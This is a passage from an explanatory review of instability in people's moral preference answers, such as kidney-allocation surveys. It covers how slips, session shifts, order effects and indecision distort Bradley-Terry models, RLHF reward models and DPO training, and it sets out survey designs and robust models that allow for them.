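Among people with stable answers, model entropy fell over the sessions, and the most important feature became more important. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have tired of the task and saved effort by looking only at the feature they cared about most. Or they may have started without a clear view, formed one by making choices, and stopped considering features they had decided were irrelevant. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should probably ignore the change if fatigue caused it, but follow the later answers if people had settled their views.

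Suppose a participant considers years of life, dependents and past crimes in the first session but only years of life in the fifth. She may have become bored, or she may have decided that the other features should not count. Either way, she now chooses the patient with more years to gain, so no model of her choices can show which explanation is right. In both cases, her answers would also become more consistent, since a single feature leaves fewer conflicts to resolve, and she would probably answer faster.

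Less noise could also explain the fall in entropy. If practice helped participants apply the same rule more accurately, later models would contain fewer accidental weights and would seem to rely on fewer features. Dropout could also have lowered average entropy. Only some of the 404 participants completed a fourth or fifth session, and the average would fall if those with high-entropy models left sooner.

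Participants' own accounts of their decisions do not settle the matter. After the fifth session, they rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the models' importances varied between the groups (*p* = 0.05), and people with stable answers reported using more features than their models did. They may still have cared about features they had stopped reading, as the fatigue explanation predicts, or they may just have found it natural to rate a feature as relevant when asked about it directly. Participants' rankings of the features matched the models about equally well in all four groups.

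The timing of the change would be more informative. Ordinary tiredness should build up during a 22-minute session and largely disappear by the next one, two days later, whereas a settled view should last. Boredom with the whole survey could also last, so researchers could follow up a lasting change by giving participants a reason to read carefully again, or by showing them the simpler rule and asking whether they endorse it. A participant who had taken a shortcut might return to her earlier priorities, while one who had settled her view should defend the rule.

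Some recent methods assume an answer to this question instead of testing it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train language models that assumes some recorded preferences are flipped, with a probability that depends on the comparison. That suits respondents like Ruth, but it would treat a real change of mind as an error to correct. *From Recommendation to Reflection* (Samkari and Eskridge, 2026) instead proposes a system that presents a decision again with its moral stakes emphasised. If the person's new choice contradicts the first, the system tries to establish whether the situation or a change in the person's values caused it. The paper describes a simulated wildfire crisis for demonstrating the system and states a hypothesis, but reports no results. A test of the system would also need a group that sees the decision again without the added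 emphasis, because wording alone can change moral answers.

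## What unstable answers do to systems that learn values from them

A slip, a passing mood and a real change of mind can all produce the same recorded answer, and a model fitted to one session can't distinguish them. Some kinds of instability move the model's weights closer to zero without changing which patient it ranks higher, while others can make it rank the wrong patient higher. In the invented example near the start, a respondent's weights were 0.08 for each year of life gained, 0.6 for each child and −0.2 for each daily drink, so one child counted as much as 7.5 years of life.

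### Noise that affects each answer separately

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a respondent compares two patients' priority scores, misjudges the difference by a random amount, and chooses the patient who seems to have the higher score. Priority scores have no natural unit, so the fitted weights express the importance of each feature relative to the size of that error. If her errors become twice as large, all her weights halve, to 0.04, 0.3 and −0.1. One child still counts as much as 7.5 years, and the same patient still has the higher score in every comparison, but the probabilities of her choices change. When the original score difference is 3.2, the chance that she chooses the higher-scoring patient falls from 96% to 83%.

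Slips have a less uniform effect because they are as common in clear cases as in close ones. If she gives the opposite of her intended answer with probability $\eta$, her chance of choosing A changes from $P$ to

$$P_{\text{slips}}=\eta+(1-2\eta)P$$

| True score difference | Chance of choosing A without slips | With 10% slips | Difference that would explain the new chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
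| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.05 |

Large differences shrink most, but one set of weights has to fit every comparison, so the fitted weights are a compromise. If the features vary independently and each follows a bell curve, all the weights shrink by the same factor and their ratios are preserved. Kidney surveys use only a few values for each feature, so the ratios in those surveys should be approximately right.

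Noise also increases the number of answers researchers need. Near the decision boundary, an answer with slip probability $\eta$ carries $(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much information as one without slips. A researcher therefore needs about 1.6 times as many answers for the same precision with 10% slips, and 2.8 times as many with 20%. The loss is greater when one option clearly scores higher than the other. At a score difference of 4, 10% slips remove almost nine tenths of the information.

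Shrinkage also occurs in reward models, which predict people's choices between replies and are used to train language models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random share of the recorded choices before training. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when Wu reversed 16% of the choices for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scored higher, hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of choices reversed. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a considerable loss of signal.

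### Shifts that last a whole session

Suppose the respondent's weight for a child varies from session to session around 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A session of 60 answers estimates that day's weight with a standard error of 0.15, so an estimate of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.89. But the researcher wants the long-run weight, for which the standard error is $\sqrt{0.15^2+0.2^2}=0.25$ and the interval runs from 0.11 to 1.09. A single session contains no information about how much the weight varies between sessions, so the estimate looks more certain than it is. Asking 600 questions in the same session would cut the reported standard error to 0.05, but the standard error for the long-run weight would still be 0.21.

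Dana, the invented respondent who applies one rule perfectly throughout each session, is the extreme case. On a children-first day, her answers would contain no contradictions, so the model would give the number of children a very large weight. It would then predict with great confidence that she will follow that rule, which she does on one day in five.

Shifts in people's answers cancel out in a population average only if different people's shifts are unrelated. If a heavy drinker's transplant is in the news on the day of a survey, many respondents may give drinking more weight than usual. Surveying more people that day would measure that day's opinion more precisely, but would not bring the result closer to their usual opinion.

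### Bias from a fixed order

Suppose a population is evenly split between two patients, but placing a patient on the left always adds ten percentage points to that patient's share. If every respondent sees the same layout, 60% will choose the patient on the left. With 100 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 70% and just about includes the true value. With 10,000 respondents, it runs from 59% to 61%, so the larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

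Always showing features in the same order can change the ratios between their weights, which ordinary noise mostly does not. If years of life always appear first and this raises their weight from 0.08 to 0.10, one child counts as much as 6 years instead of 7.5. If one patient would gain seven more years and the other has one more child, the model would now rank the first patient higher, although the respondent's own weights would rank the second higher.

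*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators did not tend to choose either the first or the second of two replies. But researchers have to test for such a bias directly, because agreement within a data set cannot rule it out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in language models' replies, randomised the order of the replies and repeatedly split its data into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched with a reliability of about 0.97. If the order had been fixed, any resulting bias would have appeared in both halves, and the reliability would have been just as high.

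### When wavering is information

Defenders of these methods can reply that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for reversals. It implies that people reverse their answers most often at the decision boundary and rarely far from it, much as the kidney participants did. Some inconsistency is even necessary for estimating how strongly a respondent prefers one patient to another. If she never wavered, her choices would reveal only how she ranks the patients, because many sets of weights would produce the same ranking. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticise the way developers use human feedback but accept part of this argument. They agree that someone who chooses a response in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training a model on it can be defensible.

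The reply holds if a weighted sum describes the respondent's priorities, her chance of choosing A depends only on the difference between the scores, that chance stays the same from session to session, and each answer is independent of the others. One session may then be enough, with no question repeated, because her answers to many different comparisons show how her choices vary with the score difference.

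Treating reversals as a sign of weak preference fails when they have another cause. Slips in clear cases make all of a respondent's preferences look weaker than they are. If her answers shift between sessions but stay consistent within each one, a model fitted to a single session treats the rule she used that day as lasting. Order effects produce reversals that depend on the survey's layout. Someone with no opinion about either patient and someone torn between two strong claims may both choose A half the time, and the model then scores the two patients equally in both cases. But the first respondent might be content with a coin toss, while the second might want more time or another person's advice.

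A more elaborate model, such as one with a separate error rate for each person, could handle some of these failures. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this option but argue that a single noise term cannot cover both answers that contain no information and answers that are informative only while the wording stays the same. They also argue that inconsistent answers can lean in one direction. In a data set where annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

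An annotator who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so severity could produce consistency. The finding therefore need not mean that inconsistency makes people more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve the resulting models.

### Asking about the closest cases

Active learning selects each survey question based on the earlier answers, and can often reach a given accuracy with fewer questions. For feature differences of a given size, the information in an answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of choosing A. An answer on the decision boundary therefore gives about 14 times as much information as one at a score difference of 4. One method estimates the boundary and selects the comparison nearest to it. A Bayesian method starts from a range of plausible weights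 and selects the comparison whose answer should narrow the range most. Both often select close comparisons, which are also the ones that people answer least consistently.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated respondents. Each respondent had random weights on between 3 and 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. The researchers then measured how often the fitted model's choices matched the respondent's on 1,000 new comparisons, averaged over 50 respondents per condition.

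| Simulated instability | Bayesian active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Noise added to each score difference | More accurate, even with a lot of noise |
| Weights drawn afresh for every question | About the same in most conditions |
| One lasting change of weights, five features | Often more accurate again after 10 to 20 further questions |
| One lasting change after 20 or 30 questions, ten features | About the same or worse |

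The method that asks about the nearest comparison was less robust and lost its advantage when the score differences were very noisy. After the respondent's weights changed, both methods had trouble because they had chosen their questions using answers that no longer described the respondent. Active learning also helped little when the respondent's rule differed greatly from a weighted sum.

The first result is encouraging because the simulated noise was realistic. With five features, one of the simulated noise levels would make a respondent contradict her own scores in roughly 12% of random comparisons. Kidney participants departed from their usual answers about that often only in contested scenarios.

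The first two rows are harder to compare, and neither condition represents someone like Dana. Features ranged from 1 to 10, so at the same noise setting, redrawing the weights changes a score difference about four times as much as adding noise to it directly. Active learning may have done worse with changing weights partly because that condition was noisier.

Wu's experiment suggests that errors in close comparisons can be especially harmful. Reversing the 30% of choices with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. However, a weighted sum should show the opposite pattern. For the simple learner described in the previous section, if the features follow bell curves and the respondent makes no errors, reversing the closest 30% of answers would shrink the weights by about 14%. Reversing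 the clearest 30% would flip the signs of the weights, so the model would favour the wrong patients. Wu also reversed every choice in the selected group, whereas an undecided respondent reverses only about half of her close choices. Those reversals make her answers less informative but do not systematically teach the model the opposite of her view.

### From individual answers to a majority

Suppose that 70% of a population favour patient A and that everyone gives the opposite answer at random 12% of the time. The share who choose A is then

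$$0.70\times0.88+0.30\times0.12=0.65$$

Random reversals can narrow a majority, for example by cutting option A's lead from 40 points to 30, but they cannot change which side has it if the rate of reversal is the same on both sides and below one half. In the contested kidney scenario C3, 71.9% of answers favoured A, and participants departed from their usual answer 12.1% of the time. If all these departures were random reversals at one common rate, about 79% of participants would have favoured A. This correction is rough because some participants changed their answers much more often than others.

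If people who favour one option reverse their answers more often than people who favour the other, the less popular option can win. Suppose 55% of respondents favour A but give the opposite answer 20% of the time, while the 45% who favour B always answer B. Only 44% of answers will be for A, and a larger sample will not correct this.

If a system adds up people's priority scores instead of counting votes, people who answer consistently have more influence, because their fitted weights are larger. One person with a score difference of 3 in favour of A would outweigh three people with differences of 0.5 in favour of B. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length, as Boerstler and colleagues did for another purpose, would prevent this, but it would give someone who answers almost at random as much influence as everyone else.

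The best-known application is the Moral Machine, a survey that presents sacrificial dilemmas and asks what an autonomous vehicle should do. Keswani and colleagues cite it and the kidney-exchange study by Freedman and colleagues as studies that elicited moral preferences only once. Neither can therefore measure how often respondents reverse their answers. In a survey as large as the Moral Machine, independent reversals have little effect on which option wins, but they make people's preferences look weaker. Biases that respondents share are a greater concern, because so large a sample has very little sampling error. Randomising the order of dilemmas and the positions of the options protects the averages from these biases, but a model of one visitor still depends on the sequence that visitor saw.

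Freedman and colleagues showed each respondent every pair once, in random order, so the sequence should not have favoured any particular pair. Random order does not correct for a preference for one side of the screen; that requires varying the patients' positions too.

Their results also limit how often respondents could have reversed their answers at random. The most favoured patient profile lost only 6.0% of its comparisons. If every answer had the same chance of being reversed, the profile would have lost at least that percentage of its comparisons, so the chance cannot have been above 6%. At 6%, the true share who preferred the top profile to the runner-up would be about 85% instead of 81%, and the runner-up's strength would be 0.18 instead of 0.24. This would hardly affect the kidney exchange, because replacing the fitted strengths with evenly spaced ones made little difference to the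 matching.

The ranking of similar profiles is more vulnerable, since people probably reverse close comparisons more often. If 55% of the population favoured one profile over another, most respondents in a sample of 289 would choose the other profile about 4% of the time by chance. With a reversal rate of 12%, this would rise to about 10%. The Bradley-Terry model combines evidence from all 28 pairs, which should reduce both risks.

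### The limit on accuracy

Researchers often compare a model's accuracy with how often people give the same answer twice, but a model can exceed that rate. Suppose someone chooses A 86% of the time. Two of her answers then match 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), while a model that always predicts A is right 86% of the time. The model does better because it always predicts her usual choice, whereas her earlier answer may have been an unusual one.

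For a group answering questions with two options, let $R$ be the average share of answers that match on a retest. If nobody's probabilities change between sessions and the answers are independent, the highest possible accuracy lies in the range

$$R\;\le\;\text{highest possible accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

If retest agreement is 76%, the maximum accuracy can be anywhere from 76% to 86%. It is 86% if everyone is equally stable, and 76% if some people never change their answers and the rest choose between the options with equal probability.

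A model can also match people's labels more often than those people agree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a "practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, had closed most of the gap. But the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on the other 42.2%, so a model that always predicted the majority choice would match an individual expert's label about 86% of the time (0.578 + 0.422 × 2/3). This figure is slightly too high, because each expert's own label helps determine the majority, but it is far above 71.4%.

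### Simulated respondents

The same problem affects studies in which a language model stands in for a particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them several surveys. They had a language model predict each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

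| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | As a share of retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

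The percentages in the last column make the simulations look better than they are. Predicting the most common answer for everybody, which requires no knowledge of the individual, scores 75%. Accuracy can also exceed the 79.5% retest agreement, and for two-option questions the limit could be as high as 88%. Interviews and surveys clearly helped, but a score of 92% does not mean that the simulation captured 92% of what is predictable about a person.

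Park and colleagues also report correlations corrected for unreliability. On questions with ordered answers, the correction raised the simulations' correlation with participants from 0.64 to 0.74. Participants' own retest correlation was 0.76, but this is not comparable to 0.74, because the corrected correlation estimates how closely the simulations match people's true scores, and its maximum is 1. In economic games, where participants made choices such as how much money to share, none of the prompted simulations was more accurate than predicting the sample average for everyone.

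*Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides a similar benchmark from more than 2,000 people. Their retest accuracy averaged 81.7% across 17 tasks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports 71.7% for simulated versions of them, or about 88% of the human figure. But the measure gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. Two people who chose points on a scale at random would score 67% on average, so a score of about 70% on those questions can mean very little. The 2026 paper adds that such benchmarks do not establish how many human answers simulations could replace.

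Language models' own moral answers can also vary with the prompt. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about diverting the trolley. It answered yes 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. Much of the difference came from refusals and unclear answers to the first question. Nine days earlier, the same version had answered yes to the first question 30% of the time.

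### Repeat labels in language-model feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used data sets of language-model feedback rarely contain two ratings of the same reply by the same person. A few recent studies do include repeat ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again and preferred the same reply in 68% of them. Agreement was 74% for the 46 pairs in which they had first called one reply much better and 59% for the 29 in which they had called it slightly better. This fits the results on closeness, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. Some of the changed answers may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

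The researchers kept only the "much better" judgements for their model, which predicted 72.8% of them correctly. The model may still have been well below its limit, although its accuracy was close to the 74% retest agreement for such judgements. The 95% confidence interval for retest agreement is about 60% to 84%, and even if the 74% figure were exact, the highest possible accuracy could be above it.

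Ghafouri and colleagues searched two larger data sets for pairs of ratings that one annotator had given to the same or very similar material. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, 20% of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, the data set of harm ratings, 36% of 673 pairs differed by at least 15 points, but more than half of these came from prompts with different meanings. Among prompts with equivalent meanings, 29% of pairs differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

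Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM and concluded that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% reflected preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages depend on their reading of the content, since they attributed every inconsistency about generic material, such as greetings, to having no preference. Such ratings may also depend on how an annotator uses the scale that day, a problem that a choice between two replies would not have. Someone could find a greeting acceptable both times, yet give it 50 once because it is ordinary and 100 another time because nothing is wrong with it.

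Some judgements are much more repeatable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of replies on a five-point scale, then rated some of the same pairs again after a long delay, with the replies in the opposite order. No rating moved by more than one point. But they were rating how similar the replies were, not which was better, so we cannot infer from this how stable their preferences would have been.

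Wu tested how firmly people hold such preferences by having fifty participants choose between replies and then explain their choices. In some trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This suggests that many of them had no strong attachment to their choice, and that asking annotators to justify an answer is a poor check on whether it reflects a lasting preference. The result does not measure retest agreement, because people who forget which text they chose might still choose it again.

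The kidney results apply best to comparisons in which each reply has a real advantage, such as when one is more helpful and the other more cautious. The same model applies, and close choices should again be the least stable. The percentages do not carry over, because a kidney comparison lists a few features in a fixed format, whereas a reply may contain hundreds of words, and an annotator can notice different ones each time. Many comparisons of replies also concern accuracy or clarity rather than a moral conflict. Developers usually pool labels from many annotators, so each person's random reversals mostly shrink the differences between scores, while biases that annotators share affect which replies the system learns to prefer.

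## Survey and model designs that allow for instability

Each kind of instability needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one kind can increase the error caused by another. For example, giving recent answers more weight makes a model more accurate for someone who has changed her mind but less accurate for someone who is only wavering.

| Why answers change | What a researcher can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
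| Slips | Repeat some questions and estimate an error rate | Fewer new questions |
| Shifts that last a whole session | Spread the questions over several days | More people drop out |
| Order and layout | Vary them, and record what each person saw | Noisier answers from each person |
| Close calls | Let people say that they are undecided | Fewer choices to learn from |
| Lasting changes of mind | Give recent answers more weight | Less use of older answers |

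### Repeating the same question

If a single answer has reliability $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ answers to the same question on different occasions:

$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If a single answer has a reliability of 0.66, the typical retest correlation for one dilemma, the average of answers from two occasions has a reliability of 0.80, and the average from three has 0.85. The formula assumes that true scores stay the same and that errors on different occasions are unrelated. If memory made the errors correlate at 0.2, the reliability of a single answer would be about 0.58, and averaging would raise it to 0.69 with two occasions and 0.74 with three.

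When a question has two options, a researcher can ask it three times and take the majority answer. Participants gave their usual answer about 86% of the time in the contested kidney scenarios. If a participant has exactly an 86% chance of giving her usual answer each time, the majority matches it with probability 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14, or about 95%.

This assumes that her answers are independent and, for a group, that everyone is equally stable. If half the group never changed their answers and the other half gave their usual answer 72% of the time, the average and the spread would be close to those observed in scenario C2. Because repetition helps least with the people who waver most, the majority of three answers would then match people's usual answers only 90% of the time.

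The timing of the repeats matters as much as their number. Ruth and Dana, the two invented respondents, both choose the patient with more years to gain 80% of the time. Ruth's noise affects each answer separately, so if she answers three times in one session, most of her answers favor that patient 90% of the time. Dana follows one rule all day, so her three answers would be identical and the figure would stay at 80%. The researcher would have to ask her on three different days to get the same improvement.

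Spreading questions over several days can make estimates more precise, even without repeating any of them. In the earlier example of a weight that varied between sessions, 60 answers from one session gave a standard error of 0.25 for the respondent's long-run weight for a child. Splitting the same 60 questions over two days would reduce it to 0.21, and over three days to 0.19.

Political scientists have developed a less demanding form of repetition for conjoint surveys, which ask people to choose between options with randomly varied features, much as the kidney surveys do. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues collected new data for eight prominent studies and closely reproduced the published results. They also found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random noise, and they offer a statistical correction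 for the bias it causes. In slides with the same title, King (2024), one of the team, advises researchers planning a survey to "add one question". The accompanying software's R-universe page, *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, says the correction needs only one repeated task.

One repeat can be enough if every answer has the same chance $\eta$ of being reversed. When a share $R$ of repeated answers match,

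$$\eta=\frac{1-\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

and dividing an observed effect by $1-2\eta$ gives the effect without the noise. If 76% of repeated answers match, $\eta$ is 14%. A feature that seems to raise a patient's chance of selection by 10 percentage points would then really raise it by about 14.

In the kidney data, repeating U1 would give an estimate of $\eta$ of 1% or less, while repeating C2 would give about 11%. A researcher who can include only one repeat per respondent should therefore repeat different questions for different respondents. A repeat in the same sitting also can't detect changes from one day to the next.

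### A plan for a 60-question survey

Suppose that a researcher can hold three sessions of 60 questions, a week apart. She could divide each session as follows.

| Questions | Number per session | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons with randomly drawn features | 42 | Fit the respondent's weights |
| Six contested scenarios, each shown twice | 12 | Compare changes within and between sessions |
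| Two uncontroversial scenarios, each shown twice | 4 | Estimate the rate of slips |
| Attention checks | 2 | Find careless sessions |

The eight repeated scenarios stay the same in every session, so each respondent answers each of them six times. A pilot survey can identify suitable scenarios. The six contested ones should involve different trade-offs, such as years of life against dependents in one and waiting time against ability to work in another, so that every respondent is likely to face at least a few close decisions. The researcher should fit the weights to the new comparisons alone, so that the repeated answers can be used to test the model separately.

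Each repeated scenario appears once among the first 20 questions and once among the last 20, so at least 20 others come between the two showings. The researcher shuffles the questions again for every session and swaps the patients' sides in half of the repeats. She can then check for tiredness by comparing answers to the early showings across sessions, and doing the same for the late showings. If the late answers disagree more often, people are probably becoming less careful towards the end.

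The plan works better for groups than for individuals. Each respondent gives 18 pairs of answers to contested scenarios in the same session. That would be enough to distinguish Ruth from Dana, but at a true rate of 12%, the standard error for one person is about 8 points, too large to distinguish 12% from 20%. With 100 respondents, the standard error of the average would be one or two points.

The repeats take up 16 questions per session. Using those questions for new comparisons would make the standard errors of the weights about 15% smaller. A researcher limited to a single session could still repeat the six contested scenarios, using six questions, but would measure only the noise within a session.

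### Varying the order and recording it

A researcher can randomise the order each person sees, or counterbalance it so that equal numbers of people see each version. Counterbalancing is safer in small samples. Randomly assigning 50 people to two orders will produce a split of 30 to 20 or worse about one time in five.

Counterbalancing every possible order soon becomes impractical, since eight patient features can appear in 40,320 orders. But eight versions are enough to put each feature in each position once, if each version moves the previous version's top feature to the bottom. Boerstler and colleagues kept the shuffled features in the same order for both patients in a comparison, which lets respondents compare the patients line by line.

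If the researcher records what each person saw, she can estimate the effect of the layout. In the Bradley-Terry model, this takes one extra term:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\lambda z)}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 when patient A is on the left and −1 when A is on the right. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, respondents choose the left-hand patient 60% of the time when the two priority scores are equal. Setting $z$ to zero after fitting the model gives predictions without the side bias. Similar terms can let a feature count for more when it is listed first, or let answers to a scenario change when it follows a particular kind of case.

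Varying the order reduces bias in a population's average, but it adds noise to each person's answers. A researcher who mainly wants to compare people may therefore prefer to give everyone the same order. Their answers will then share a bias, which does little harm to the comparison but distorts any conclusion about what people prefer overall.

### Letting people say that they are undecided

Most pairwise comparisons force a choice. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. In their first study, 60 people answered 15 questions about who should get a kidney and had to pick a patient each time. Another 62 people could also choose to flip a coin.

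| Answers | Forced choice | Coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| For the more popular patient | 751 | 581 |
| For the less popular patient | 149 | 74 |
| Flip a coin | – | 275 |

In the forced-choice group, 83% of answers favoured the more popular patient. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, people did so 30% of the time. Leaving those answers out gives the more popular patient 89%, and counting each as half a vote for each patient gives 77%. Both figures differ significantly from 83%, though the tests seem to treat a person's 15 answers as independent.

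If the groups were otherwise alike, and the coin option affected only the people who used it, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient under forced choice. Many people who choose the coin therefore probably lean towards one patient. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people can be undecided even when the options are not nearly equal. The vote counts alone don't establish this, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 71% lean for a fairly small difference of 0.9 between priority scores.

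In another of their examples, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose a patient, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. The forced answers would probably be very stable on a retest, even though most people think the difference is too small to decide who gets a kidney.

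In a second study, with 132 people in each group, every participant judged 40 random comparisons. McElfresh and colleagues used half of each person's answers to fit several models of indecision and the other half to test them. The models assume that people are undecided for different reasons: because the patients' scores are close, because they are far apart, because both patients have strong claims, because neither does, or because neither patient is better on every feature. In the first of these models, the chance of choosing the coin is

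$$P(\text{coin})=\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{d}+e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the priority scores and $\lambda$ reflects how readily the person declines to choose. With $\lambda$ = 1, she chooses the coin 58% of the time when the scores are equal and 27% of the time when they differ by 2.

No single model predicted best for everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the closeness model predicted best for 29, the two-strong-claims model for 22 and the standard model for only 5. A small neural network did best for 30 people but predicted poorly for many others. With only 20 test answers per person, some of these results must be due to chance.

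The two models based on score differences also beat the standard model in the forced-choice group, typically giving about 63% probability to the answer a person chose, compared with 58%. This is weaker evidence about indecision than it seems, because the two models make opposite assumptions and did equally well. The researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1, but these two models' formulas double the effect of each weight, which lets them represent firmer preferences. The models based on strong or weak claims don't double it, and they did no better than the standard one.

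Letting respondents decline to choose has drawbacks. It removed nearly a third of the choices in the first study, and some people may decline to avoid responsibility for a hard decision. Researchers can recover the lost information by asking anyone who chooses the coin flip which patient they would pick if they had to. Separate options for "the claims are equally strong" and "I can't decide" would help distinguish indifference from indecision. Respondents could also rate the strength of their preference, but people use rating scales differently, and the same person's use of a scale can change from day to day.

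Models can learn how often people decline to choose more easily than they can learn in which cases people decline. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that language models of 2024 and 2025 rarely opted to flip a coin instead of choosing, even when the researchers reworded that option. They then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people in each group of the indecision study and tested them on each person's remaining ten answers.

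| | Forced choice | Coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Language models before training | 54% to 58% correct | 41% to 46% correct |
| Language models after training | 69% to 77% correct | 56% to 66% correct |
| Decision tree trained on the same answers | 78% correct | 64% correct |

After training, the language models often chose the coin, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where people chose the coin. If people chose the coin about 30% of the time, as in the earlier study, this is little better than choosing it at random. The models received no information about which person they were predicting, so they could not learn who tends to be undecided. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the whole distribution of people's answers instead of predicting a single answer.

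### Models and their assumptions about change

| Model | Assumption about change | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error rate | Weights stay fixed, and slips are independent | Answers shift together for a whole session |
| Separate weights for each session | Weights vary around a lasting average | The person changes her mind for good |
| More weight on recent answers | Change lasts, and the latest preferences matter most | Late answers reflect tiredness or a passing mood |
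| Noise-robust training | Preferences stay fixed, and every recorded choice has the same chance of reversal | Reversals are common in some comparisons and rare in others |

A model with separate session weights treats each session's weights as the person's long-run weights plus a random shift. It needs data from at least two sessions. It works well for Dana because it allows the rule she used on one day to differ from her lasting view.

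The two remaining models come from research on language models and build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between replies without first fitting a separate reward model. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to changing preferences by giving older choices less weight. A choice made $k$ time steps before the latest one counts $\gamma^k$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, a choice made 14 steps earlier counts about half as much.

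They tested the method on simulated changes, for example by labelling earlier pairs of replies with one reward model and later pairs with another. When nearly all the preferences had recently changed, the method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. In one set of tests, however, they set $\gamma$ using the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. In a simpler simulation, though, any value of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy.

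This weighting loses information when preferences haven't changed. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, 100 time steps of data carry only about as much information as 39 equally weighted steps. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in their test where preferences stayed the same, perhaps because they had thousands of choices. A survey with three sessions per person has much less data, so the lost information matters more.

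Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead assume that preferences are fixed and that each recorded choice has been reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. Ordinary training penalises the model for favouring the rejected reply. Let $L_{+}$ be that penalty for the choice as recorded and $L_{-}$ the penalty if the choice had been the opposite. The robust version uses

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{+}-\varepsilon\,L_{-}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

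On average, the effects of the reversed choices cancel out, so the penalty is the same as the true choices would have produced. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error, which grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reversal rate. That factor is 1.25 with 10% reversals and 1.67 with 20%. The method requires a value for $\varepsilon$, so they try several and keep the one that works best on held-out data.

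The uncontroversial scenarios in the 60-question plan are better than the contested ones for estimating $\varepsilon$, because almost every unusual answer to an uncontroversial scenario is a slip. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for people wavering between close options, so using their reversal rate in contested scenarios as $\varepsilon$ would count that wavering twice.

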